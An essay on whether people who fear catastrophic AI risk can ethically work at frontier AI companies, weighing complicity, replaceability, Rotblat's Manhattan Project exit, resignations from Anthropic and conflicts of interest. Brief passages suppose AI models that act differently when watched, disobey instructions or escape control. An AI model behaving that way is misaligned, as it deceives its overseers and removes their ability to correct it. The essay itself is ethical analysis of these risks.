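An engineer who worries about AI is less to blame for helping to scale it because they don't share the company's purpose, but more to blame because they understand the danger better than a confident colleague does. Good intentions therefore don't excuse someone who knowingly makes a large contribution to scaling.

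Being replaceable isn't a complete excuse either. Lepora and Goodin count a contribution as potentially essential if the wrong would depend on it in some possible scenarios. Their example is a second assassin who stands by in case the first one misses.

Lepora and Goodin also allow that complicity can be the lesser evil. An aid agency may have to give supplies to a warlord to feed starving people. They think it is more honest for the agency to admit that it is helping to do something wrong than to plead its good intentions. A safety researcher could likewise admit that strengthening a frontier company contributes to a wrong, but defend it as the lesser evil.

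### The reply that nobody is worse off

MacAskill would reply that taking part leaves nobody worse off. In his example, Sophie is considering a job as a petrochemical engineer, and someone else would take the job if she didn't. He says that if the people threatened by climate change understood her choice, they would all ask her to take it. He compares her with Jim, who would be shooting a man already about to die.

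This reply is in one way stronger when the harm is extinction. A surgeon who kills one patient to save five sacrifices that patient for other people. Extinction would kill everyone, so a job that lowers the total risk improves every living person's chance of survival without sacrificing anyone for others. If the safety researcher in the earlier calculation reduces the risk by 9.4 in a million, everyone has a reason to want that person hired.

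But MacAskill's reply fails if the total risk goes up at all, so being partly replaceable isn't enough. The thousandth engineer's 24 minutes already account for the work others would have done, so everyone faces a slightly higher risk unless the engineer's donations or influence remove at least as much. An investor can use the reply only by showing that others would have invested the same money just as soon, or by offsetting the harm.

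MacAskill's well-informed victims also agree with Sophie about the facts. Real people might think that a safety researcher has overestimated the benefit, or that the company should stop altogether, and nobody has asked them. The agreement they would give if they accepted the researcher's estimates is weaker than actual agreement. And although each worker may leave no one worse off, the workers together may still make people worse off, as Parfit's torturers do.

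### 80,000 Hours' test for harmful jobs

In *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, the charity 80,000 Hours advises against almost any career that directly does serious harm, even if it seems to do more good overall. It gives the same advice to people who care only about results, because such jobs can damage their reputation, character and motivation. It adds that nobody should be certain that only results matter, a view that about 24% of 931 philosophers accepted or leaned towards in one survey.

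80,000 Hours distinguishes four situations:

1. The job does more harm than good, so nobody should take it.
2. The job does more good than harm but breaks an important moral rule, as killing one person for their organs would. It is probably still wrong.
3. The job does more good than harm, and the harm is of a permissible kind. It may be a good choice if nothing better is available.
4. The job isn't actually harmful. It may also be a good choice, depending on the alternatives.

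The second and third situations are the hardest to tell apart. As a rough guide, 80,000 Hours suggests that a job can be permissible despite breaking a moral rule if its benefits are 100 times larger than its harms. People who care mostly about results might accept 10 times, while people with stricter views might demand more than 1,000. If the benefits fall below the threshold, someone considering the job should check whether it would use harm as a means, whether the victims have consented, and whether the arrangement is exploitative or unjust. When the harm is only a side effect, 80,000 Hours thinks that benefits two to five times as large may be enough.

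Its example of an exception is Oskar Schindler, who was in an emergency and knew that the people he saved were in mortal danger. A safety researcher might also claim to be in an emergency, but can't identify anyone they have saved. Schindler also ran his factories inefficiently, and a pretraining engineer who does the job well is doing the opposite.

The table applies the test to the invented figures used earlier. In the last row, the engineer donates enough to add one outside safety researcher to the field. This researcher is as effective as the one in the first row and causes no speed-up.

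| Job | Benefit per million | Harm per million | Benefit ÷ harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher, original assumptions | 10 | 0.6 | 17 |
| Same, but a year's delay cuts risk by 10 points instead of 2 | 10 | 3 | 3.3 |
| Same as the first row, but safety research is a tenth as effective | 1 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Pretraining engineer who funds safety research | 10 | 0.9 | 11 |

None of these jobs comes close to 100. The researcher in the first row would reach it only if they sped AI up by less than three minutes instead of 16. The public hasn't consented either, so a strict reading of the procedure would rule out all four jobs, along with many ordinary activities that put strangers at slight risk without asking them. The lower standard for side effects therefore seems more reasonable. By that standard, the first and last jobs pass, the second is borderline and the third fails. An engineer who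 donates nothing and has no useful influence is in the first of 80,000 Hours' situations, as is an investor who keeps the profits.

80,000 Hours warns that its ratios are for cases where the benefits and harms are certain, and that people should be more cautious in real cases. It also advises people to look for a less harmful job that is nearly as good. This advice counts heavily against the donating engineer, who could probably earn a high salary elsewhere in the software industry, but less against a safety researcher who needs access to frontier models. The charity is also cautious about joining a harmful industry to improve it, but finds this more acceptable in a position that doesn't directly do the harm.

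### A good role in a harmful institution

Carlsmith knows safety researchers at institutions he thinks are more likely than Anthropic to do net harm, and he believes these researchers are both doing good and acting rightly. He acknowledges that good results don't settle whether a job is permissible. He doesn't offer a full theory of when it is, and relies partly on a reasonably strong intuition about people he knows.

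He thinks Anthropic has a serious chance of causing, or helping to cause, human extinction or disempowerment, and that everyone who works there should face that directly. He also thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone.

Critics answer that nobody may gamble with other people's lives without their agreement, whatever competitors are doing. If several gangs are planning to kill a man, another gang can't justify joining in by planning an attempt that is less likely to succeed. Defenders instead compare a careful AI company to a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a dying patient. But a surgeon needs the patient's permission, except in an emergency when the patient is unconscious, and that exception doesn't cover the public, who can be asked.

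The comparison with murder is unfair in one respect, because no frontier company is trying to kill anyone. The comparison with surgery is closer, and shows why the objection applies more strongly to some jobs than to others. A pretraining engineer helps perform the operation, and an investor pays for it. A safety researcher is more like a nurse who checks the equipment for an operation that will happen anyway. The nurse can still do wrong, for instance by making the surgeon confident enough to try something more dangerous, or by reassuring the family without good reason. But someone who only makes an unauthorised operation safer isn't gambling with the patient's life as the surgeon is. Carlsmith's view is therefore plausible for safety researchers whose work doesn't mainly help the company go faster, and much harder to defend for people who do capability work.

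### Why Rotblat left and others stayed

The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb, because he feared that Germany would build one first and thought the Allies needed their own to deter Hitler from using his. In an interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, he says that he soon doubted whether his presence was justified, but kept working, unhappily, because he couldn't rule out a German shortcut to a bomb.

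In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 memoir, Rotblat recalls his shock in March 1944 when General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. When Rotblat learned late that year that Germany had abandoned its bomb programme, he asked to leave. Security officers wrongly suspected him of spying and forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was going. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren writes in *Retrospective* that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

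Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined mainly because of Germany. Rotblat talked with them before he left and long afterward, and heard several reasons why they stayed. The most common was that they wanted to find out whether their predictions were right, and these scientists meant to discuss the bomb's use only after the test. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide what to do with their work.

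The hope of saving American lives was a new moral reason to continue, whether or not it was a good one. Curiosity and ambition explain why people stayed but don't justify their staying. Those who postponed the discussion until after the test left themselves only three weeks before the United States bombed Hiroshima.

Rotblat's departure did not stop the bomb, and he might have had little reason to leave if he had weighed only the results. He left because his justification for taking part no longer applied. He spent the rest of his research career on medical uses of nuclear physics. He and the Pugwash organisation, which he had helped to found, shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize for their work against nuclear weapons.

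He could tell when to leave because his reason for joining depended on whether Germany was building a bomb. The belief that someone else will build dangerous AI anyway is harder to test, since there will nearly always be another company or country to point to. People who join a frontier company for that reason could still decide beforehand what would make them leave, such as their employer refusing a verifiable agreement to slow down that its main rivals had accepted.

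## Whether it is inconsistent to fear scaling and contribute to it

Rotblat worked on the bomb until his reason for doing so disappeared. Many people at frontier companies think they still have good reasons to stay, and critics accuse them of inconsistency. In *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, the columnist Parmy Olson finds a "contradiction" in a company that presents itself as the careful one while building ever more powerful agents. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport writes that Anthropic's staff think they are building a weapon of mass destruction and have no interest in stopping. Whether either criticism is fair depends on exactly what the people at these companies believe.

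### Three beliefs that fit together

Suppose someone accepts all of the following:

1. Scaling carries a serious chance of catastrophe.
2. Nothing scaling offers is worth that chance.
3. I contribute to scaling.

These beliefs are consistent, even though they sound contradictory, because they can all be true at once. For example, if the chance of catastrophe would otherwise be 20%, the invented safety researcher from the earlier calculation lowers it by 9.4 in a million.

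| What happens | Chance of catastrophe from AI |
|---|---|
| Nobody scales AI | 0% |
| Companies scale AI and the researcher takes the job | 19.99906% |
| Companies scale AI and the researcher stays out | 20% |

The researcher can believe that scaling isn't worth the risk, which means thinking that the world in the top row is by far the best. But they can only choose between the other two worlds, and taking the job leads to the better one.

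To find fault with the researcher, a critic has to add another premise. The critic could claim that the researcher's work raises the total risk after all, with nothing to make up for it, or that nobody may ever join such a project, whatever difference they make. Either claim, together with the three beliefs, implies that the researcher is doing something wrong. But the researcher's beliefs contradict one another only if the researcher accepts the critic's claim and also denies doing anything wrong. An engineer who admits to making things worse without an excuse should leave the job, but still has consistent beliefs.

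### Who accepts what

Newport rejects the first belief. He doesn't think agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, although he expects them to do a lot of harm if companies give them hacking tools and leave them unsupervised for days.

Carlsmith, who puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, accepts both the first and the second. Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to create modern AI, goes further in his open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), writing that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable". He probably means the sort of risk that companies are now taking, since the literal claim would also rule out his own nonprofit, LawZero, which is building AI meant to be safe by design.

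Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* describes a camp of accelerationists who expect the benefits of AI to outweigh its risks. They may be mistaken about the risks, but it is not inconsistent for them to contribute to scaling.

Almost everyone at a frontier company contributes to scaling, since even safety work usually speeds AI up a little, but they can still deny that their part raises the total risk. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, writes that he works there because he hopes his research will make extinction less likely. Carlsmith makes the same claim about his own job and, with less confidence, about Anthropic as a whole. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, says that humanity is taking far more risk than it should. But he doesn't see the race as a coordination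 problem, because too many of those involved want to race. If he is right, the others would probably keep racing even if one company left.

### Must everyone who fears AI stop?

The blogger Scott Alexander calls the rule against taking part SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Under his definition, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, employees who worry about misaligned AI should quit whether they work on capabilities or safety, and even if their company is better than its competitors. Under SURA, companies should also stop, even if they expect the race to continue without them.

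Alexander opposes this rule. He supports working for a global pause, but he thinks one probably won't happen, and that humanity's survival may then depend on whether the companies employ people who take alignment seriously. In his view, telling those people to leave would sacrifice the fallback plan for the preferred one.

Invented numbers show what the dispute turns on. Suppose that a global pause has a 20% chance of happening, and that AI turns out well 95% of the time with a pause and 75% of the time without one. A wave of resignations then does two things:

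1. By alarming the public, it raises the chance of a pause from 20% to 22%. Each of those 2 points replaces a 75% chance of success with a 95% chance, so the gain is 0.02 × 0.20, or 0.4 percentage points.
2. By weakening the companies' safety teams, it lowers the chance of success without a pause from 75% to 74%. This matters in the 78% of cases where no pause happens, so the loss is 0.78 × 0.01, or about 0.8 points.

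The resignations do more harm than good. They would have to raise the chance of a pause by nearly 4 percentage points to break even. But if AI would turn out well only 10% of the time without a pause, each point added to the chance of a pause is worth over four times as much. The gain from the resignations then rises to 1.7 points, which makes them well worth it.

Alexander is fairly optimistic about the fallback. He puts the overall chance of doom at 25%, and thinks a really good effort without a global pause has a better than 90% chance of working. Oliver Habryka replied that he found it "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz is less sure than either. He agrees people should prepare for the case where no pause happens, but thinks reasonable calls to quit probably help even then.

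Few people seem to hold the rule without exceptions, and Mowshowitz reports that this is rare even among those who worry most about AI. He thinks that building something that might kill everyone is "rather deontologically evil", meaning that it breaks a moral rule whatever the results. But he allows that someone might decide to do it anyway, and thinks they should then admit what they are doing.

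A strict rule would also have to define what counts as taking part. Alexander compares working at a frontier company with using its models, since customers help pay for scaling. Mowshowitz rejects the comparison because one person's subscription has a tiny effect, while an engineer at the company is deliberately building the dangerous technology. This distinction is reasonable, but it depends partly on how much difference each person makes, which the strict rule was supposed to ignore.

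### Four separate charges

People who call an AI researcher inconsistent may have any of four faults in mind, and each needs its own evidence.

| Charge | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Their beliefs contradict one another | They accept that their work makes catastrophe more likely, with nothing to make up for it, and still insist that it is right |
| They act against their own aim | By their own estimates, the job raises the risk, or they could reduce it more elsewhere |
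| They don't really believe in the danger | They dismiss it in private, or never give anything up when the belief would require it |
| They hold others to a rule they break | They tell others to stop while doing the same thing in the same circumstances |

Someone who fears scaling and contributes to it can be inconsistent in one sense but not in others. For example, an engineer who stays for the salary, knowing the work is harmful, acts against their own aim but may be completely sincere about the danger.

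Consistency is also a fairly low standard, since anyone can escape all four charges by worrying less. Bengio writes that for a long time he told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would fix it in time. While he believed that, his research was consistent with his beliefs. He now thinks those beliefs were wrong, and that he held them because he wanted to keep doing the work.

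### Whether they mean it

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 produced unusually good evidence of what people inside the companies believe. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, he wrote that executives and senior researchers often tone down their fears for the press and express them more strongly in private. If the fear were only marketing, we would expect them to express it more strongly in public. Marks wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned.

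Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right, that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and that he put the chance above 10% within a decade. Joe Benton, whom Hubinger used to manage, writes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that Hubinger means the figure. He adds that Hubinger had worked on the problem for almost a decade, since long before language models made anyone rich. Benton had already left Anthropic when he wrote this, so he had less reason to flatter the company.

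Coxon himself gave something up. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before his shares in Anthropic would have become his.

None of this shows how strongly the belief guides people's everyday decisions. In an interview with TIME, which The Bhutanese reprinted as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, Coxon said that it takes time "to fully internalize emotionally" that everything may go wrong. But ordinary behaviour is a poor test of sincerity. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone by 2036 still has good reason to pay into a pension, because they think there is a 90% chance that it won't. A better test is what people do when the danger should change their decision, such as when their company proposes to train a much stronger model.

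By that test, the companies do less well than their researchers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in. But OpenAI also told reporters that it had started training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released on 28 August. Bengio argues that the heads of the big companies don't act like people "who truly believe they have a choice", which is different from accusing them of not believing in the danger. A chief executive may sincerely fear AI and also believe that stopping is impossible. Training a stronger model is as consistent with those beliefs as with indifference. The way chief executives responded to a workable offer to stop together would be much better evidence of what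 they believe.

### Whether they act against their own aim

Coxon is the clearest candidate for the charge of inconsistency, because he spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, helping to build the abilities he now fears. When TIME asked whether he regretted it, he answered "Definitely", but added that the world had looked very different three years earlier. If he thought then that the danger was small or distant, he was wrong about the facts but not inconsistent. The charge fits his last months in the job better than his earlier work.

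He also tried less drastic remedies first. According to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*, he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. A week before he resigned, he switched from pretraining to safety research, but this didn't relieve what he called a "feeling of impending doom". Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but feared that it would have to cut corners as competition intensified.

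If he had only weighed costs and benefits, he might have stayed in the safety job, at least long enough to find out whether he was good at it. He left, saying "I can't be part of this anymore", and described entering the race as a "hubristic gamble" that no private company should launch. He seems to have left as much because he thought taking part was wrong as because of his own effect on the risk. But he didn't tell his colleagues that they all had to quit. Fortune (2026) quotes him asking them whether to keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or to "call for different conditions".

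Coxon's departure may have achieved far more than his week of safety research. Within days, the leaders of rival companies agreed that it was time to slow down. But Lichtenberg (2026) observes in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023, with much less effect. Someone who resigns hoping to repeat Coxon's success should expect a small chance of a large result.

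Hubinger stayed at Anthropic without giving a reason. In his reply to Coxon, he wrote that the company was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, infers that he accepts the argument Coxon rejected, that stopping would leave the lead to whoever worries least. She calls his position a trap rather than hypocrisy. Her inference is plausible, but a researcher in Hubinger's job could also have Marks's simpler reason, that the research might prevent a disaster.

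The lack of a plan can be a reason to stay or a reason to leave. If researchers could still find one in time, its absence makes each of them more valuable. If they almost certainly can't, working on it inside the company does little except help the company continue. Hubinger acts against his own aim only if he believes a plan almost certainly can't be found in time, and nothing he wrote suggests that he does.

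Benton shares Hubinger's fears but made the opposite choice, leaving Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join the independent evaluator METR. He describes his former colleagues as caught between being replaced by less conscientious people if they stop and possibly taking part in enormous harm if they continue. He doesn't accuse them of choosing wrongly. He left because he thinks governments are unlikely to restrain AI while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening inside them. He writes that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever finding out.

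Benton and Hubinger can therefore both be acting sensibly even if they agree about the danger and about the value of safety research at Anthropic. They may differ only in what they could achieve elsewhere. A skilled evaluator may have an excellent alternative at METR, while a researcher who needs to train frontier models may have none.

The size of someone's risk estimate doesn't settle whether they are being inconsistent either. Free Press Journal reports that Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, puts the chance of extinction at 70% unless there is stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown. A higher risk makes capability research worse, but it also leaves more risk for safety researchers to reduce. Some people also leave without much fear of extinction. David Robinson, the lead writer of a safety report for one of OpenAI's Astra models, resigned over what he saw as a broken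 safety culture. Mowshowitz describes Robinson's worries as mundane in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*.

### Carlsmith's case for joining

Carlsmith is a harder case because, before starting at Anthropic in November 2025, he had written that neither it nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He had spent much of the previous year working out the best plan he could, which he says amounts to getting lucky or getting AI systems to solve the problem for us.

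He went because he thought that helping to design Claude's character might be the best thing he could do, and that he would learn how the work is done after years of writing about it from a distance. He wasn't certain, and himself raised the serious objection that most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey their instructions, in which case better instructions would achieve little. Writing "do not take over the world" is easy compared with building a system that obeys. He gave this objection some weight but still thought the job worth trying.

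He also considered whether people like him should work only on restraining AI development, which they might do better from outside AI companies. He answered that the main benefit of restraint is more time for safety research, so somebody has to do that research, and that a company's staff can promote restraint too.

His beliefs are consistent. He thinks that the world should not be scaling AI, that it will do so anyway, and that his work makes it go slightly better. Whether he acts against his aim depends on the last belief, which is the weakest of the three. His work shaping Claude's character could easily make the product more attractive, and he admits that he might do more good elsewhere.

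### Bengio's call to leave

In his letter of October 2026, Bengio asks safety-minded employees to leave the frontier companies, but he doesn't accuse those who stay of contradicting themselves. He says he isn't judging them, and grants that there are "real reasons to continue", above all their access to information and resources that the public lacks.

He disputes two of their premises instead. He thinks safety teams are not slowing the race enough, partly because their work can conflict with the company's aim of making the next model easier to ship. He also thinks they have a better place to work in LawZero, which does not answer to shareholders. He reports that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work.

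Bengio recruits for LawZero, so he has an interest in people accepting his second point. His first point is also weaker than it looks, because a safety team can reduce the risk without slowing anything down, for instance by finding a fault in a model before release. But the money matters, because every well-funded place to work outside the companies makes it harder for a safety researcher to argue that there is no better option.

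### Whether they ask of others what they won't do themselves

Newport is wrong that Anthropic's researchers declared no interest in stopping. In the thread Newport quotes, Marks wrote that many staff "desperately want to slow down" and that he had signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Someone who wants a rule for everybody, including themselves, isn't a hypocrite for declining to follow it alone.

The charge of inconsistency is stronger when a company calls for something it could do immediately on its own. Olson reports that Anthropic had recently refused to let a British AI security agency test its latest model. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's call, in the same month, for every frontier company to admit outside evaluators, starting with Anthropic. If the company kept refusing qualified testers without a good reason, it would be breaking its own rule.

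### What a consistent contributor should be willing to do

Someone who holds the three beliefs and defends their job by claiming that it lowers the risk takes on some obligations. These obligations follow from what the person already believes, so a critic can ask for them to be met even if the two disagree about whether the person should quit.

People who believe nobody should be scaling AI, but help to do it, should say so in public. If they are right, governments and voters need to know that the people doing the work think this. If they stay silent, outsiders may also mistake the presence of safety researchers for a sign that all is well. Hubinger, Marks and Carlsmith have all met this standard. Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith agreed with the company that he could write freely about AI as long as he spoke only for himself, and that he would need its approval only for writing about his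 work there. Coxon found people at Anthropic open about the danger and people at OpenAI much more guarded, partly because OpenAI worried about leaks.

People who excuse scaling AI by saying that someone else will build it anyway should, to be consistent, support a verifiable halt that binds everyone, since nobody else could then build it. If they oppose a workable halt, they must have some other reason for scaling. Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, quotes the commentator Ruxandra Teslo as finding that some people in the industry want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own. That wish is coherent only if they help to bring about the outside force.

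Support for slowing AI is mixed. Coxon wants the leading companies at least to agree not to speed up the use of AI to build its successors, and has suggested a temporary ban on improving capabilities. Benton would consider it a win just to hold progress at its present pace. He points out that companies could face antitrust lawsuits for agreeing to restrain themselves, so a company that wants such an agreement should be lobbying for legal protection. Carlsmith supports the right kind of global ban on superintelligence but hadn't signed a public statement calling for one. When a reader asked why, he said he was unsure about the statement's demand for strong public support and might still sign. Marks signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks only for the tools that would make a slowdown possible. Amodei supports pacing but opposes a general pause, so he may not accept that AI's benefits fall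 short of its risks.

Anyone who says their job lowers the risk is making a factual claim, and should be able to say what would prove it false and lead them to leave. Olson complains that under Anthropic's reasoning "nothing could make it stop". That isn't quite right, because the company currently promises to delay in some situations, but those situations are few. Carlsmith says he would leave if he came to see the job as a mistake, and would treat losing his freedom to write as a strong reason to go, but he doesn't list events that would change his mind about the danger. Hubinger's reply to Coxon includes no conditions for leaving.

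Karnofsky has been more specific, speaking only for himself. If he ran a company whose AI could do unlimited harm and was showing concrete signs of wanting to, he would no longer want to be part of it. If the signs were unclear, he would ask whether governments and rivals would act if he announced a halt, or just laugh. But a model that can tell when it is being watched may not show signs until it is too late. It would be safer to add conditions for leaving that don't depend on judging a model's intentions, such as the company breaking a written safety commitment or moving the person to capability work.

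If two jobs would reduce the risk equally, someone who fears scaling should take the one that speeds AI up less. Hubinger and Marks do safety research, and Benton has moved to an evaluator that sells no models. Coxon met this standard only in his last week at Anthropic. A pretraining researcher with the same fears could meet it only if every job with similar influence or pay were at least as harmful.

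## How far to trust one's own estimate

Someone who says their job lowers the risk has usually made that estimate themselves, and the job may pay them several hundred thousand dollars a year. Errors that come from wanting a particular answer mostly favour that answer, whereas random errors would make the estimate too optimistic about as often as too pessimistic. People can predict the direction of this bias and try to allow for it.

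Such errors can easily change the result. In the earlier calculation for a safety researcher, less favourable values for two inputs turned a net benefit into a net harm. Small errors also multiply when they all lean the same way. Suppose a job's true ratio of benefit to harm is 0.5, but the person estimating it chooses values for four inputs that each raise the ratio by 25%. Because 1.25⁴ is about 2.4, the estimate comes out at 1.2 and the job looks worth taking. None of the four choices would look dishonest, since the real uncertainty about each input is far larger than 25%.

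### What a conflict of interest does to judgement

Motivated reasoning is reasoning that favours the conclusion a person wants to reach. A common cause is a conflict of interest, which is a personal stake in a question that someone is supposed to judge fairly. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call the process "moral seduction" and argue that professionals often don't realise how much it has affected them.

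In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested whether auditors' judgments depend on who hired them. The 139 participants, all from one of the four largest accounting firms, each read five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time and the second group 21%, although all had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias".

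In a second experiment, 112 people negotiated the sale of a company in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All four read the same documents. Each agent then gave the experimenters a private valuation, and earned a bonus if it was close to the $14 million estimated by a panel of experts. The sellers' agents gave an average of $17.6 million and the buyers' agents $9.8 million. The bonus gave them a reason to be accurate, so they probably believed their own figures. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $0.1 million on average, but those valuations were $4.2 million below the experts'.

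Some agents received a flat fee, some earned more if their side got a better price, and some hoped for future business. These differences had no significant effect on the private valuations, whereas taking a side had a large one. A salaried employee with no shares could therefore still be biased towards their company. But the experiment doesn't show that shares worth millions of dollars are harmless. The agents were playing for a few dollars, and there were only 56 of them, so Moore and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate effect.

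Evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that money does matter. The Notre Dame Center for Ethical Leadership's *Four Ways to Avoid the Pitfalls of Motivated Moral Reasoning* discusses a study of unsafe products and chief executives paid in stock options. One of them received 56% of his pay in options while running Johnson & Johnson, which had 70 product recalls in five years. The Center thinks such executives probably rationalised one risky decision after another without ever choosing to endanger customers. Options encourage gambling more than ordinary shares do, because their holders gain if the price rises but don't share fully in the loss if it falls.

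*Conflict of interest disclosure in biomedical research* describes observational studies in which researchers with financial conflicts were more likely to choose comparisons that favoured a treatment and to publish conclusions that didn't fit their results. Selection may explain part of this, since companies have reason to fund researchers who are already enthusiastic.

### Whether safety staff should hold shares

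When Carlsmith announced in 2025 that he was joining Anthropic, he accepted that owning shares might bias him. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose value. A commenter asked why he would take them at all, arguing that someone who helps judge whether a model is safe shouldn't lose a fortune if it isn't. Measurements of the danger are so poor that the right decision will seldom be obvious, and even honourable people tend to rationalise when the evidence is ambiguous.

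Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real, especially for a decision as costly as leaving the race. But he didn't want to turn the money down casually. He could give some of it away, and he also cared about security, his family and the freedom to fund his own projects. He decided to accept the shares for now and to reconsider if his role or the situation changed.

An Anthropic employee defended keeping the shares they already held. They said they had never noticed the shares affecting their judgement when they argued inside the company for things that would cost it money. They thought friends, colleagues and even the choice to live in Berkeley or San Francisco had far more influence. Another commenter replied that people aren't aware of everything that sways them. The employee conceded that outsiders had no reason to take their word for it.

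The employee's view of colleagues fits the experiments quite well, but the employee's claim not to have noticed any bias of their own is weak evidence, because the buyers' agents hardly noticed theirs either. The case against shares is strongest for people whose judgement could stop a release. For everyone else, shares still affect the decision to stay, since employees who leave early lose any shares that haven't vested, or become theirs to keep. Coxon left Anthropic before any of his had vested, though according to Axios he still has shares in OpenAI.

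If safety staff alone gave up their shares, they would earn much less than capability researchers, and some talented people would choose capability work instead. Carlsmith raises the possibility of paying safety staff the same amount in cash. This would remove most of the conflict of interest without making the jobs less attractive, although employees would still have a salary to protect.

### Status, colleagues and self-image

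Yoshua Bengio worked mainly in universities, so money does little to explain why he set aside the risks of AI. In 2019, he read a draft of *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book on losing control of AI. He recalls in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he understood the argument intellectually but kept "looking the other way". He thought human-level AI was decades or centuries off, and he kept trying to make neural networks reason deliberately. After ChatGPT and its successor came out, he shortened his estimate to 5–20 years.

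Bengio thinks the obstacle was his view of himself. Most people want to believe their work is good and find it painful to consider that it might be terribly destructive. In his 2026 letter, Bengio described the result as "believing what I needed to believe". Some of his earlier confidence may have been an honest mistake, since few experts expected AI to improve so quickly, and people who change their minds can judge their former selves too harshly. Still, he had encountered the argument more than three years before he acted on it.

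Colleagues can make the same evasion easier. In a passage that Bengio quotes, Coxon describes "almost resignation" among people at the companies, who accept that the race is happening and try to make their own work as safe as they can. A new employee who hears this every day may come to see the race as inevitable. The job also brings prestige and the pleasure of knowing things that outsiders don't.

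Carlsmith published his main views on AI before he joined Anthropic, so he can compare his later views with them. He also planned to stay in touch with people who disagree with the company. But he declined to promise that he would never move closer to his colleagues' opinions, because they might know something he didn't. That is reasonable, but if he does change his mind, it will be hard for him or anyone else to tell whether the cause was learning or social pressure.

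Agreement among colleagues is also weaker evidence than it seems. People who think scaling is too dangerous to assist mostly don't apply to work on it, and some employees who come to that view leave. Those who remain would largely agree with one another even if they were wrong.

### When the most optimistic person decides

This kind of selection can cause harm even if nobody is biased. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. All of them want what is best for the world, but they make random errors in estimating the action's value. If each acts on their own estimate, the person with the highest estimate decides for the whole group, which is known as the unilateralist's curse.

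Suppose an act's true value is −1, on a scale where 0 is neutral. Agents' estimates are right on average but have a standard deviation of 2, so about two-thirds fall within 2 points of the true value.

1. An agent acts if their estimate is above 0. That takes an error of more than +1, or half a standard deviation, which has a probability of 31%.
2. The chance that one agent holds back is therefore 69%.
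3. The chance that ten independent agents all hold back is 0.69¹⁰, or about 2.5%.
4. The chance that at least one of them acts is about 97.5%.

In general, if each of *N* agents has a probability *p* of acting, the chance that somebody acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several ways to avoid the curse. The agents could share their evidence, each require a higher estimate before acting, or defer to a vote. The table applies two of these to the same invented example, and adds a good act worth +1 to show how often each rule would block something useful.

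| Rule | Chance that the bad act happens | Chance that the good act happens |
|---|---|---|
| One agent decides alone | 31% | 69% |
| Any of ten can act if their estimate is above 0 | 97.5% | Over 99.9% |
| Any of ten can act if their estimate is above 2.6 | 31% | 91% |
| Ten agents vote and need a majority | 5% | 83% |

The higher bar brings the risk of the bad act back to what it was with one agent, and most good acts still go ahead. A vote prevents the bad act even more reliably. But these results assume that the agents make independent errors. If all ten had read the same essays and made the same mistake, they would act or hold back together, and the chance of the bad act would be 31% whether they voted or not.

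One reply, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, points out that the curse isn't inevitable, because agents who know they are fallible act more cautiously. This supports the higher bar, but the bar helps only if people apply it.

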